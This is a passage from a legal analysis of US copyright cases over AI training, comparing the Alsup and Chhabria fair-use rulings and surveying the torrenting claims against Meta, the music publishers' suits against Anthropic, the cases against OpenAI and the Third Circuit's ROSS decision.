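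Alsup's order suggests the objection that, under the dilution theory, an author could defeat fair use by pointing to sales lost to books that nobody had any right to stop. When the authors complained that Llama could imitate their style, Chhabria himself accepted that copyright does not protect style. He would answer that the author is suing over the training copy, and that the later books are only evidence of the harm that copy caused.

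Alsup's best answer on the downloads is that the lost sales would no longer be isolated if every company downloaded pirated books instead of buying them. Chhabria asked what would happen if everyone did the same when he considered a market full of AI-written books, but he applied that test less fully to the purchases Meta avoided.

Chhabria can reply that if copying a whole book for training is fair, a company has to get the text from somewhere, and that the appeals court did not make Google buy the books it scanned. This is a fair point about the need for a first copy, but it does less to explain why a company may use a pirated one, because the libraries that supplied Google had lawful copies.

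Each judge therefore seems more convincing on the issue he took more seriously. Chhabria better explained why *Sega* may not fit language models, and Alsup better explained why a free copy of a book that is for sale harms the book's market.

### What the Copyright Office said

The US Copyright Office had considered both issues about six weeks earlier, in a May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training. It took the position on dilution that Chhabria later adopted. It read the fourth factor as covering any effect on the potential market for a work, and warned that AI systems can produce text quickly enough and in large enough quantities to dilute the market for the kinds of work they were trained on. It acknowledged that courts had not yet addressed this kind of harm.

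The Copyright Office said that a developer's knowing use of pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question. Neither judge quite took this view. Chhabria thought Meta's use of pirate libraries made no difference on the evidence he had, while Alsup doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale. Courts don't have to follow the Office's views, but its report gives authors some official support for both arguments.

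### The torrenting claims that Meta still faces

The Kadrey case continued after Meta's victory because the authors also claimed that Meta had uploaded pieces of their books to other people while downloading them with BitTorrent. Copying a work and distributing it infringe separate rights, so Chhabria left this claim for later. A Meta engineer had written a script to prevent uploading after a download finished, but it apparently did not prevent uploading during the download.

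The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), issued on 25 March, let the authors suing Meta add a claim for contributory infringement, which alleges that Meta helped other BitTorrent users to infringe. Judge Chhabria agreed "reluctantly", because the authors' lawyers could have added the claim more than a year earlier. He allowed it because the way torrents work might give Meta a defence to the direct distribution claim, and he did not want other authors to suffer for the lawyers' mistake. He repeated that Meta had won on training because of missing evidence, not because training on protected works is always fair use.

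On the same day, the Supreme Court made contributory claims harder to prove. In *Cox v. Sony*, it ruled that an internet provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, as Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026) explains. MLex points out that the decision may help Meta less, because the authors are complaining about Meta's own use of BitTorrent. Chhabria also allowed a contributory claim by the publisher Entrepreneur Media to go ahead, though ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta’s motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media’s contributory infringement claim* (2026) criticises him for not discussing *Cox*.

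Meta's defence extends Chhabria's reasoning about downloads to uploads. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that the company considers any uploading "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because BitTorrent users upload by design and torrents were the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk. This argument is harder to make than the one about downloading, because Meta needed the books to train Llama, but the strangers who received pieces from Meta were not training Llama. Chhabria had also noted evidence that users could change the settings to prevent uploading during a download.

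Three other plaintiffs tried to use its competitors' practices to prove that Meta had a choice. In August 2026, Chicken Soup for the Soul, the academic publisher Cognella, and Cambronne, the journalist John Carreyrou's company, demanded records of the torrent software that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused because experts could test the software themselves.

Hixson has been more willing to order evidence from Meta. On 11 September he ordered the company to hand over the command histories of every server it used for torrenting. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that on 19 October he ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided to download LibGen or Anna's Archive or to use torrents. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it later deleted. Nine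 days after that order, Chhabria took over three more lawsuits by authors against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

Anthropic also used BitTorrent. The settlement protects it from claims over uploading the listed books, but owners of other works can still bring them.

### Can a torrent infringe if no model used the file?

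In a case about films, Judge Eumi Lee of the same court treated torrenting as infringement in its own right. Strike 3 Holdings and another producer of adult films accuse Meta of torrenting at least 2,396 of their films between 2018 and 2025. Meta asked Lee to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the producers had not shown that any particular AI model had trained on their films.

On 11 June 2026, Lee refused to dismiss the case, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). She distinguished it from two earlier cases, against Google and the AI company Mosaic. The plaintiffs in those cases had complained about copies made during training, so they had to allege that their works were in the training data. The film producers were complaining about the downloads and uploads themselves, so what Meta did with the files afterwards did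 not matter.

This only partly supports Alsup's separation of acquisition from training. Lee was deciding whether the complaint described an infringement, and Meta did not dispute at that stage that downloading and uploading the films would infringe copyright. She did not consider fair use. Meta could still argue that training justified the downloads, though that would be awkward if it also maintained that employees or visitors had downloaded the films for personal use.

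### Music publishers and Anthropic

Lee is also hearing a case in which music publishers, including Universal, Concord and ABKCO, accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics. The publishers learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, and in August 2025 they asked to add claims about this. Lee refused on 8 October 2025, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). The case therefore concerns how Anthropic used the lyrics, not whether it pirated them.

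The music publishers suing Anthropic claim that Claude's output infringes, which the Bartz authors did not. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through what Claude wrote, and that neither was fair use. Alsup had said that infringing output would make his "a different case", and this is close to the case he described. At a hearing on 30 October, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

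The publishers brought their piracy claims in a second lawsuit, over sheet music and songbooks. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* values the case at $3 billion, which equals the maximum of $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims against Anthropic and Dario Amodei, which covered more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to revise their complaint. The dismissal does not establish that pirating songbooks for training is fair use.

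Sony Music and Warner Chappell have also sued Anthropic. They accuse it of taking lyrics and sheet music from websites and datasets, and of "destructively scanning" printed music, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Their suit could let another judge consider Alsup's finding that Anthropic may scan a printed work it has bought if it destroys the paper.

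### Authors who opted out, and the cases against OpenAI

Authors who opted out of the Anthropic settlement can still sue over the pirated library, but another judge might not agree with Alsup. A judge who preferred Chhabria's approach might excuse the downloads as a step toward training. An author who gave up about $3,100 in the hope of winning as much as $150,000 could then end up with nothing.

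Some writers have chosen to sue individually. In December 2025, Carreyrou and five others sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and three other AI companies over pirated books, without asking to represent a class. Suing individually avoids the ownership disputes that could have defeated the Bartz class, but each writer has to prove their own claim and meet the registration rules for statutory damages.

The main group of authors' cases against OpenAI is in New York. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's output, including detailed summaries of their novels, infringed their copyrights. He did not decide whether that output was fair use, or whether OpenAI needed a separate legal justification for acquiring pirated copies. Van der Sar writes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has admitted using books from pirate libraries.

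Because of the location, Stein has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions. OpenAI can cite that court's approval of Google's scanning. The authors can cite its rulings against Texaco, which photocopied articles for its researchers, and against the Internet Archive, which lent out its scans. Alsup and Chhabria drew on some of the same decisions but did not have to follow them.

### The first appeal about AI training

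On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It ruled against the developer, the start-up ROSS Intelligence.

ROSS built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on headnotes, short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

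Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright to protect them, and that ROSS's use of them was not fair because it served a very similar purpose and ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

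Kevin Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the *Thomson Reuters* decision as a warning to companies like Anthropic. Authors Alliance thinks the court damaged fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to a phrase when there are very few ways to express its idea.

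The decision threatens Anthropic's win on training less than it might seem. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the hearing that ROSS's tool was not generative, that headnotes take relatively little creativity, and that ROSS competed with its source more directly than other AI companies do. The judges observed that the tool created no new expression, which is how Alsup had distinguished the case. But the creativity point helps authors, because copyright protects novels more strongly than legal summaries.

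The ROSS appeal offers almost no guidance on piracy. ROSS got its material through a contractor, not from a pirate library. The trial judge asked the Third Circuit to decide only whether Westlaw's material was original and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. The court therefore had no reason to decide whether a company that trains on a work must separately justify acquiring it.

### Which questions have an appellate answer

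| Question | Who has answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fair to train a non-generative tool on a direct competitor's material? | Third Circuit | No, in ROSS's case |
| Is it fair to train a generative model on whole books? | Alsup and Chhabria | Yes in both cases, though Chhabria expects many companies to lose |
| Does market dilution count against fair use? | Alsup and Chhabria | Alsup says no, Chhabria says yes |
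| Does training excuse downloads from a pirate library? | Alsup and Chhabria | Not for Anthropic's permanent library, but yes for Meta |
| Is it fair to scan a purchased book and destroy the paper? | Alsup | Yes, if the file stays inside the company |

An appeals court has answered only the first question, and its answer binds federal trial judges only within the Third Circuit. The Ninth Circuit could settle the others for California, but it lost one chance to do so when Bartz settled. In June 2026 the Kadrey authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his training decision, arguing that judges had already reached different results, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. An appeal in that case could put both the dilution theory and the pirated downloads before the Ninth Circuit, because Chhabria decided them together.
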